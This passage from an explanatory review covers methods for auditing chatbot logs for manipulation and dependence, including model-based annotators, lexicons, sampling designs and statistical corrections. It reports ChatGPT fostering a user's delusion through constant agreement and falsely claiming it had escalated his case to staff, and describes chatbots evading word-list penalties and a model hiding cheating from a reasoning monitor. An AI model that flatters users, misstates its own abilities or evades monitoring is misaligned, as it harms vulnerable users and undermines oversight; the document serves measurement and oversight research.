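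Companies have since released stronger models than any in the table. GPT-5.4 flagged only 10 per cent of harmless responses in the 2026 test of covert influence described earlier, though that task was easier in some ways. The 2025 results are therefore more useful for understanding how such detectors fail than for estimating how often current ones do.

### A model as annotator of real logs

Moore and colleagues could not annotate all the logs of the 19 harmed users by hand, so they defined 28 behaviours, which they call codes, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them. The codes include a user saying they feel isolated and a chatbot claiming to be sentient. For each code, the model received a message with the three before it and returned an explanation, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. Most codes were applied to a message only if it scored at least 7, and the most sensitive ones only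 if it scored at least 9.

To check these annotations, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each message. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9 per cent of the messages, a kappa of 0.566, while the people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.613. The researchers call the two kappas comparable, but a majority verdict is usually more stable than one person's opinion, which made it easier for the model to match.

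The model missed 8 cases and raised 116 false flags. Half of the 560 messages were in the sample because the model had flagged them, so the overall figures don't describe ordinary messages from the logs. Among the 280 chosen at random, only 19 of the model's 49 flags were correct, a precision of 39 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 26 to 53 per cent). Precision would probably be lower in ordinary chats, because these logs came from people in serious trouble and many of the behaviours were common in them.

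Accuracy also varied greatly between codes. There were only 20 test messages for each, so the figures below are rough.

| Code | Correct flags | Kappa, model and human majority | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User endorses a delusion | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
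| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or chat | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The model did best on behaviours that are stated outright. Isolation and claims of sentience often come in recognisable phrases, so a good lexicon might do fairly well on these too. For facilitating violence, human annotators agreed with one another but not with the model, which suggests that the model's labels were wrong. This weakens the study's finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases where users had expressed violent thoughts, though the model's precision is probably higher in those cases than in the test sample, because encouragement is more likely after a violent message.

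The human raters also barely agreed with one another about grand significance. The study reports it in 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages. If only 4 in 13 of the model's flags are correct and it misses no cases, the true figure is about 12 per cent. But the raters disagreed too much to provide a firm basis for either figure.

Some of the model's mistakes resemble those of a word list. It counted "Roger that, Commander Data" as platonic affinity. When the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife, the model marked the message as discouraging violence against others, although the message was probably about self-harm. The model also marked a mystical passage about resurrecting a human body as encouraging self-harm, as did one of the three people.

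Handling role-play took many revisions to the instructions. The final definitions exclude fictional threats of violence, but a model that sees only the three preceding messages may be unable to detect that a story began fifty messages earlier. Excluding fiction can also hide harm. One participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

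Euphemisms cause the opposite error. Moore and colleagues warn that their tool may miss some of the many indirect ways people can refer to suicide. Two of the researchers checked the flags for suicidal and violent thoughts by hand, but this cannot recover messages the tool didn't flag. The researchers recommend using the tool only to compute broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

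### OpenAI's classifiers and a million-word log

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, took a similar approach on a larger scale in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They made about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their tool, EmoClassifiersV1, consists of 25 language-model prompts in two levels. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot calling someone "honey".

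A specific prompt runs only if the model finds at least one related theme. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but a theme missed at the first level can keep the specific prompt from running at the second. If a chatbot uses a pet name in what otherwise looks like a conversation about tax, the tool may record that no pet name occurred.

Phang and colleagues say they validated each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They also found that the results correlated with users' survey answers, which is useful evidence about broad patterns but not about particular flags. The standard version uses an any-hit rule, which they acknowledge favours false positives in long conversations. They describe the output as descriptive statistics rather than a precise account of individual interactions.

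The design protects privacy because the system stores only the labels and nobody reads the conversations, but this also prevents anyone from checking whether a particular flag was right. The researchers could not have confirmed flags by hand, as Moore and colleagues did, without giving up some of that privacy.

Because the team published the classifiers, an outsider could apply them to the chats of Allan Brooks, a user whom ChatGPT had convinced that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher (Fortune, 2025), obtained the chats. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes a log of over a million words.

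*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that Adler ran some of the OpenAI classifiers on a sample of 200 messages. According to Futurism, they flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of the user's "uniqueness" in more than 90 per cent. With 200 messages, sampling error is only about five percentage points either way. The greater uncertainties are the classifiers' error rate and how often they would flag ordinary chats, since an enthusiastic chatbot might also score high for agreement while helping someone plan a birthday party.

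The log is strong evidence of harmful behaviour, whatever the classifiers' precision. It also shows a limit that models share with word lists. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation and that staff would review it as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A lexicon of safety language would have counted those sentences in the chatbot's favour, and a language model might have too. To establish that such a promise is false, a detector needs information about what the product can do as well as the transcript.

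### What LIWC adds to an embedding

Adding LIWC scores might improve a detector that already uses embeddings. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to predict which participants had a depression-related label in five sets of recorded interviews and speaking tasks in English and Chinese. None of the material came from chatbots. One of the researchers, Ryan Boyd, also helped develop LIWC-22, so the study is not purely outside criticism.

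Researchers added each person's LIWC scores to a classifier that already used features of that person's speech and an embedding of the transcript. In the simplest comparison, this raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for people with and without the label, by 0.003. With two other sets of speech features, macro-F1 changed by 0.002 and −0.008.

An improvement would not have shown that the psychological categories were responsible, because extra numbers can help a classifier for other reasons. The researchers therefore replaced the real LIWC scores with three kinds of substitute:

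- scores mathematically mixed together, so that no number stood for a named category
- another participant's scores
- random values drawn separately for each category

The real scores had no consistent advantage over any of them, and no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its main test treated each of the five datasets as a single observation, so even if LIWC had helped in all five, the p-value could not have fallen below 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The effect sizes are more informative. Replacing each person's LIWC scores with someone else's lowered macro-F1 by at most 0.008 in the two main comparisons, while doing the same with transcript embeddings lowered it by 0.082. The embeddings appear to have carried much more information about the labels.

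Yeh and colleagues tested whether the other features already contained what LIWC measures by trying to predict the LIWC categories from those features. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the mean. That may be because the study had so few participants, so it remains unclear why LIWC added so little. The researchers still value LIWC as a way to describe a group's language in terms that people can inspect. Their results don't show that LIWC is useless on its own, or that it would add nothing to a detector of manipulation.

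### The three methods compared

| | Lexicon | Embedding-based detector | Model-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Almost none, apart from rules for things like negation | The whole passage, though who did what to whom may be lost | Earlier messages too, if the prompt includes them |
| Subject confounds | Severe when a listed word is technical vocabulary | Severe when distance mostly reflects the topic; training on varied examples helps | Fewer errors from single words, but error rates still vary by setting |
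| Rare cases | Many false flags, and misses when people use unlisted wording | Useful as a first screen | Can be precise with a strict threshold, but people must check the flags |
| Cost | Negligible | Low | Highest, and rises with the length of the text and the number of questions |
| Privacy | Runs on a local machine | Can run on a local machine | Open models can run locally; commercial models usually require sending the text to a company |
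| Repeatability | Exact with the same edition and settings | Exact or nearly so with the same model and software | Can vary between runs, prompts and versions |
| Explanation | The exact words behind each flag | Similar examples, but seldom a clear reason | Quotations and reasons, which may not show what caused the decision |

A screen that uses little compute can reduce the number of messages a larger model has to read, as in the two-stage system tested on WildChat. Embeddings are more promising than a lexicon for screening because they can catch unlisted wording. A lexicon is still a reasonable choice when a behaviour, such as saying goodbye, has a small set of standard phrases.

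### The case against models

Small changes to a prompt can alter the results more than replacing one model with another. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, asked GPT-4o to name the manipulative tactics in a dialogue, choosing from a list of 11. On part of MentalManip, accuracy was 0.11 with a plain prompt, 0.22 with examples added, and 0.45 with a two-stage prompt that first asked the model to describe how each person behaved. On MultiManip, their own collection of 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, accuracy ranged from 0.27 to 0.42. An auditor who tries several prompts and reports only the best can easily overstate how well a detector will do on new conversations.

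The same prompt may also give different answers from one run to the next. Moore and colleagues ran Gemini at its default temperature, a setting that lets chance affect the output, so a second run would probably change some labels. Running the detector several times and combining the answers can reduce this variation, but it does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) used this method with Claude Opus 4.1, which judged each message in several independent passes.

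Version changes are harder to handle, because a company can update or withdraw a commercial model. If flags for dependence rise by a fifth after a detector update, users may not have changed at all. Georgetown Law criticises OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identifies sensitive conversations, and notes the company's own warning that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". This makes it almost impossible for outsiders to interpret a trend in the published figures. Researchers who keep a copy of an open model can avoid silent updates, though the copy will gradually fall behind newer models. Dictionaries also change, but anyone with the old edition can rerun it.

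A model may also miss faults it shares with the chatbot. If similar training has led both to treat constant praise as polite, the detector may not flag flattery. In ChatbotManip, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models wrote the conversations, and models from the same families then served as detectors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic likewise used Claude to rate conversations with Claude. Moore and colleagues used a more independent judge, Google's Gemini, for conversations that were mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models from different companies can still share errors because they are trained on much the same text. The best check is to compare a sample of the labels with human judgements.

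A model's stated reasons can also make a bad decision look well founded. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a competing method flagged a harmless chat about a visit and gave a numbered explanation that mentioned guilt induction, an emotional appeal and distraction. Their own model correctly left the chat unflagged, partly because it interpreted "stupid cow" as possible banter. Both explanations sound plausible when read alone. A lexicon's list of matching words explains much less, but it is an exact record of what produced the flag. In the study of harmed users, Gemini had to supply quotations, which is a useful compromise because a reader can at least check that the message contains them.

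### When human readers disagree

All these tests use human labels as the correct answers, yet people often disagree about what counts as manipulation. The last row of the table covers behaviours in real chatbot logs, but not manipulation.

| Dialogues | People judging each item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Films (MentalManip) | 3 | 0.596 |
| Web videos (ReaMent) | 3 | 0.52 |
| Reality show (MultiManip) | 5 | 0.429 |
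| Simulated chatbot (ChatbotManip) | 3 | 0.61 |
| Logs of harmed users, 28 codes | 3 | 0.613 |

The figures are kappas, except ChatbotManip's, which is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Agreement on ChatbotManip's individual tactics was lower, with alphas from 0.17 for negging to 0.59 for peer pressure. Alpha can be low for a rare tactic even when people usually agree, so Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for unbalanced data. AC1 was 0.76 for emotional blackmail, whose alpha was 0.24, but 0.24 for gaslighting. Their finding that 56 per cent of the persuasive conversations contained gaslighting therefore depends heavily on who labelled the conversations.

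A simple model shows how much such disagreement limits a test. Suppose half of the items are manipulative, and each reader is right with probability a, independently of the others. Two readers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and their kappa is (2a − 1)². If kappa is 0.6, a is about 0.89, so a perfect detector would disagree with any one reader about 11 per cent of the time. Combining readers' judgements helps considerably, since the majority of three readers would be wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time.

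The remaining errors matter much more when manipulation is rare. In a random sample of 1,000 messages with 10 true cases, the majority would correctly label nearly all of the 10 but would also label about 35 harmless messages manipulative. A perfect detector would flag only the 10 true cases, so its recall measured against the majority's labels would be about 22 per cent. The real distortion is probably smaller, because people rarely see manipulation in obviously harmless messages, such as a request for a recipe.

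Researchers often deal with disagreement between readers by testing detectors only on items that every reader labelled the same way. This removes about 27 per cent of MentalManip and 33 per cent of ReaMent. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the test is easier because the borderline cases are gone. Gao and colleagues used these reduced sets, so the error rates in their comparison don't cover dialogues that readers disagreed about.

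Readers may disagree because some of them made a mistake or because they have different standards. In the study of harmed users, a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the ground. Two of the three readers did not count this as misrepresenting its abilities, but the researchers later thought that they probably should have. More careful reading could settle that case, but not whether "You're leaving already?" is manipulative, because people who understand the sentence may still disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say.

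## How should a lexicon be built, tested and corrected before its output is used?

An auditor can prevent some disagreements between readers by defining the behaviour before choosing words for the lexicon. Suppose an auditor wants to know how common dependence is in 1,000,000 conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Much of the evidence for dependence lies outside the transcript, so the auditor settles for a definition that readers can apply to the text: the user describes difficulty or distress at being without the chatbot. Without a definition, the word list would determine what counts as dependence. An entry such as "miss*" would count missing a chatbot as dependence, even though nobody had decided that it should.

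### Choosing the words

The auditor starts with the six entries from the earlier example, which are just the words that came to mind: "addicted", "alone", "depend*", "miss*", "need*" and "only friend". King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, found that people are very bad at choosing keywords this way. They asked 43 people, mostly political science students, for words that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, from 10,000 Twitter posts containing "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the posts.

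The median list had eight words. The group produced 149 different words, but 66 per cent of them occurred to only one person. When the participants did the same for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the median was seven words, and 59 per cent occurred to only one person. No two people produced the same list.

These differences can change a study's conclusion. King and colleagues collected tweets with each of the 43 Boston lists and measured the average sentiment of each set. Some lists made the public mood look extremely negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they found more messages of solidarity. A dependence lexicon built around "only friend" would likewise find different users from one built around "can't write without".

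People recognise relevant words far more easily than they recall them, so King and colleagues had a computer suggest candidates. Applied to dependence, their method has five steps:

1. The auditor collects a small reference set of clear cases, such as conversations in which users say in earnest that they can't get through the day without the chatbot.
2. The auditor chooses a larger search set that probably contains more cases.
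3. A program trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then applies them to the search set. The conversations that they mistake for reference cases are the useful ones, because they may express dependence in other words.
4. The program ranks words by how well they separate those conversations from the rest of the search set.
5. The auditor picks suitable words from the ranked list and repeats the process.

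King and colleagues ran their program once, with no human choosing the words, on 4,291 tweets about the bombings and 9,892 earlier tweets about Boston. The program's top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words from all 43 people, and generally higher precision. The program also made errors that a person would catch, such as listing "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words that indicated other subjects.

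That test was easier than finding dependence. The two groups were easy to separate because nobody could have tweeted about the bombings before they happened, and about 30 per cent of the search set was relevant. When King and colleagues reduced the relevant share to 1 per cent, precision dropped quickly after the first few words. The auditor should therefore look for words in conversations where dependence is more common, perhaps those about loneliness, and test the finished list on ordinary logs.

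Suppose this produces 40 phrases. Before testing, the auditor finalizes the list and decides to flag a conversation if the user's own messages contain at least two of the phrases.

### Why the test needs new transcripts

A lexicon will look better than it is if the auditor tests it on the same transcripts used to choose its words. For example, an auditor might have 50 dependent conversations, 50 harmless ones and 10,000 candidate words that have nothing to do with dependence. If each word has an independent 5 per cent chance of occurring in any conversation, the chance that a given word occurs in at least five of the dependent conversations and none of the harmless ones is 0.104 × 0.077, or 0.8 per cent. On average, about 80 of the 10,000 words will therefore look like perfect indicators of dependence by chance.

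If any one of those 80 words triggered a flag, the lexicon would almost certainly flag all 50 dependent conversations and would flag none of the harmless ones. It would also flag about 98 per cent of new conversations, dependent or not. Real words are not this random, but names and current events can cause the same problem. If a dependent user often mentions a dog called Biscuit, "biscuit" may look like a sign of dependence.

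The auditor should divide the logs by user before anyone reads them. If one user's conversations were split, words specific to that user, such as "Biscuit", could appear in both parts. One group of users can supply the words and help to set the flagging rule, and another can supply the final test. If a poor result leads the auditor to change the list, the test transcripts have helped to build it, and the new list needs to be tested on transcripts from other users.

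### Labelling without seeing the flags

Before the test, the auditor writes a coding guide with a definition, examples and rulings on borderline cases. For example, the guide should settle whether to count as dependent a programmer who can't work when the service is down, or a user who writes "I'd die without you" after getting a pancake recipe. The auditor can try out the guide on spare conversations and revise it, but must not change it during the test.

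Readers should see flagged and unflagged conversations in random order, with no highlighted words. If they know the lexicon flagged a conversation, they may look harder for dependence in it, which would inflate the lexicon's apparent precision. At least two people should label each conversation independently, so that the auditor can report how often they agree.

They also need to judge the same unit that the lexicon flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of errors by customer transaction agents, mixes units by combining a flag rate for single turns with a recall figure for types of error. It describes the resulting correction as only an order-of-magnitude illustration. An auditor who flags conversations needs recall measured on conversations, even if figures for single messages are easier to get.

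### Which conversations to read

This example borrows a rate of 0.076 per cent from the Claude study, where it was the rate of severe reality distortion potential. If that were the true rate of dependent users, a random sample of 2,234 conversations would contain only one or two. The auditor therefore samples flagged and unflagged conversations separately within each subject, and reads a larger share of the flagged ones. All the numbers in this table are invented.

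| Subject | Flagged? | Conversations | Read | Judged dependent | Conversations represented by each one read | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Yes | 4,400 | 220 | 28 | 20 | 560 |
| Relationships | No | 45,600 | 600 | 1 | 76 | 76 |
| Programming | Yes | 2,600 | 130 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Programming | No | 397,400 | 500 | 0 | 795 | 0 |
| Other | Yes | 3,680 | 184 | 6 | 20 | 120 |
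| Other | No | 546,320 | 600 | 0 | 911 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 2,234 | 35 | | 756 |

The readers judged 1.6 per cent of the sample dependent, but that figure is about 20 times too high for the logs as a whole because the auditor oversampled flagged conversations. To correct for this, each case found among the flagged relationship conversations is counted as 20, since the auditor read one in 20 of them. The weighted total is 756 cases, or 0.076 per cent of all conversations.

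The lexicon flagged 10,680 conversations, of which an estimated 680 were true cases, so its precision is 6.4 per cent. Its estimated recall is 90 per cent (680 of 756 true cases). Specificity is 99.0 per cent overall but only about 92 per cent in relationship conversations.

Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this design, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each day it draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on how often people viewed it and on a model's risk score. The score affects which items are selected but is never used as a label. A small minimum weight gives even low-risk items some chance of selection, and the final estimate weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance. A language model then labels the sample, and Pinterest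 checks its decisions against human labels.

### Why recall is hard to measure

Suppose the auditor had read only 300 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and found no dependence. The 3/n limit used earlier would then be 3/300, or 1 per cent. *Missing data as data* credits this limit, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

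If an auditor reads 300 unflagged conversations and finds no case, the upper limit on the rate of missed cases is 1 per cent, about 13 times the base rate of 0.076 per cent. One per cent of the 989,320 unflagged conversations would be about 9,900 missed cases, compared with the 680 that the lexicon found, so recall could be anywhere from about 6 to 100 per cent. To show that recall was at least 50 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 4,400 unflagged conversations without finding a case.

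The larger sample in the table does not solve the problem, because its estimate of 90 per cent recall depends on the one case that readers found among 1,700 unflagged conversations. The estimate would have been 100 per cent if they had overlooked that case. If they had found one more in the "other" group, it would have represented 911 conversations and lowered the estimate to 41 per cent.

Experts should reread the most influential cases, as Dobi and colleagues have them do before accepting a sudden rise as genuine. But checking only the positives would bias the estimate downwards, because it removes false positives without finding cases that readers missed. The auditor can avoid this by also sending the experts some conversations that readers judged harmless, without saying which are which.

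The auditor could make the search more efficient by scoring the unflagged conversations with a language model, reading more of those with high scores and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This helps if the model finds dependence expressed in unlisted words. Cases that both the lexicon and the model miss would still be among hundreds of thousands of low-scoring conversations, of which the auditor can read only a few.

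### Correcting the flag rate

If an auditor knows a detector's recall and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen formula can estimate the true rate from the flag rate. It starts from the fact that flags come from true cases and false alarms:

flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

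*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For the invented lexicon's flag rate of 1.068 per cent, the formula gives (0.01068 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.076 per cent. But small errors in specificity change the result greatly.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
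|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | −0.49% |
| 90% | 98.95% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.076% |
| 90% | 99.05% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.14% |

A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the inputs is wrong. The detector raised fewer flags than its supposed false positive rate would produce even if nobody were dependent. The auditor would need to read a random sample of about 150,000 harmless conversations to estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

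Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8 per cent on 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flag rate below 3.2 per cent became an estimate of zero. This is sensible, but readers could easily mistake the zero for evidence that there were no cases, so an auditor should also report the uncorrected result.

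The error rates are also estimates, so a confidence interval should include their uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count". It repeatedly draws random samples from both the audit results and the human-labelled data, and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates reflects uncertainty about both the detector and the audited models.

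Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against correcting one set of results with error rates from another. Fiedler used the correction formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, to measure how well a language model could tell right exam answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for two models could make the less accurate one look better. Fiedler also cites earlier work showing that corrected estimates can have larger errors than uncorrected ones.

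The invented lexicon has a seemingly excellent score of 0.89 on this measure, but reusing its error rates could still be badly misleading. Suppose that relationship conversations grow from 5 to 12 per cent of the total the next month, and nothing changes within each subject. The true rate of dependence rises from 0.076 to 0.16 per cent. The flag rate rises from 1.07 to 1.64 per cent, partly because specificity has fallen to 98.5 per cent. If the auditor still assumes 99 per cent, the formula returns 0.72 per cent, a ninefold rise when the true rate has only doubled.

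The auditor should therefore re-estimate the error rates for each month, or make the correction separately for each subject. Dobi and colleagues draw the posts for this check with the same sampling design as their main measurement. They recommend a correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and for the invented lexicon it is more than nine tenths.

No formula can correct the output of a detector that flags nothing. In one batch examined in *Catching One in Five*, a language-model judge found no errors, so the number it had missed could be estimated only from human labels.

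### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

An auditor who has read a well-designed sample can estimate the true rate directly, as in the table, without the Rogan-Gladen formula. Two newer methods use the automatic labels to make these estimates more precise.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simpler correction. The auditor calculates the lexicon's flag rate for all conversations, then has people label a random sample. Within that sample, the auditor subtracts the lexicon's flag rate from the human one to estimate how far the lexicon is off, then adds the difference to the flag rate for all conversations.

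Suppose people label 2,000 random conversations and find two cases, while the lexicon flags 21 of the same conversations. The difference is (2 − 21)/2,000, or −0.95 percentage points, so the estimate is 1.068 − 0.95 = 0.12 per cent. If the lexicon flagged one of the two cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.57 per cent. The human labels alone would give 0.10 per cent, with an interval of about 0.01 to 0.36 per cent, so using this lexicon makes the estimate less precise.

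A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, avoids this by multiplying the automatic labels by a weight chosen to reduce variance. For this lexicon the best weight would be about 0.06, so each flag would count as a small fraction of a case, and the variance would be only about 6 per cent lower than with human labels alone. A detector with higher precision and recall would help much more.

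Design-based supervised learning is more flexible because people need not label a simple random sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for questions such as whether dependence is more common among heavy users. Each conversation gets a predicted value based on the automatic label and other information. If a person has also labelled the conversation, the method adds a correction:

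adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose a flagged conversation has a predicted value of 0.1 and a 1 in 20 chance of being read. If nobody reads it, its value stays at 0.1. If a reader judges it dependent, the value becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1, and if not, it becomes 0.1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.9. These values make no sense for a single conversation, but their errors cancel out on average because each conversation read also represents 19 unread ones.

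The correction matters even when the automatic labels seem accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when automatic labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others. For example, a dependence lexicon might raise more false flags for heavy users just because they write more.

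Both methods can work with a poor detector, but they need sound sampling. Egami and colleagues require that every conversation have a known chance of selection above zero, so an auditor cannot read only flagged conversations. The human labels must also be correct. The guarantees apply only to large samples, so one missed case among 1,700 unflagged conversations is not a sound basis for estimating recall with either method.

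The labels used for the correction must not have been used to build the detector. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. If there are too few labels to divide permanently between building and correction, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use them for both. The usual method, which Egami and colleagues also use, is to split the labels into several groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. This works for a model that a computer can retrain in minutes, but it is awkward for a lexicon that a person chose by reading transcripts, because that person can't forget them before making the next list.

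### When the word list becomes a target

Even a well-tested lexicon can stop working if a company uses it to train a chatbot. Suppose the company penalises replies that contain "I need you" or "please don't leave". The chatbot may learn to say "before you go, I want to say one more thing" instead. Its score would improve, but its manipulation would become more effective, since this kind of line kept people chatting longest in the farewell study.

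People also avoid certain words when they know that a program is looking for them. In 2012 Chinese social media sites censored posts that named the politician Bo Xilai. King and colleagues found that users instead wrote "bxl" or "bu xing le", which means "not OK" and has the same initials. These users evaded the filter deliberately, but a chatbot can do so without intending to, because training strengthens whatever replies escape the penalty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run, relevant only as an analogy, in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.

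A lexicon of users' words is vulnerable too. If a chatbot learns to change the subject whenever someone says "I can't cope without you", users may stop saying it and remain just as dependent. A milder version of the problem arises when a company tests several models and releases the one with the lowest score.

An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the list secret until the audit is over and writing a new one for the next audit. People still need to keep reading unflagged conversations, because this can find behaviour that has moved to new wording.

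### What to disclose

A report based on a lexicon should include:

- the full list and its version, the flagging rule, and whose words it counts
- where the words came from, and whether any of the same users appear in the test
- the coding guide, how often readers agreed, and whether they could see the flags
- how many flagged and unflagged conversations people read in each subject, how the auditor selected them, and how many cases they found
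- precision, recall and specificity with confidence intervals, or a plain statement that recall is unknown
- the uncorrected flag rate beside any corrected one, including negative estimates
- whether the company used the list to train the chatbot or to choose between versions
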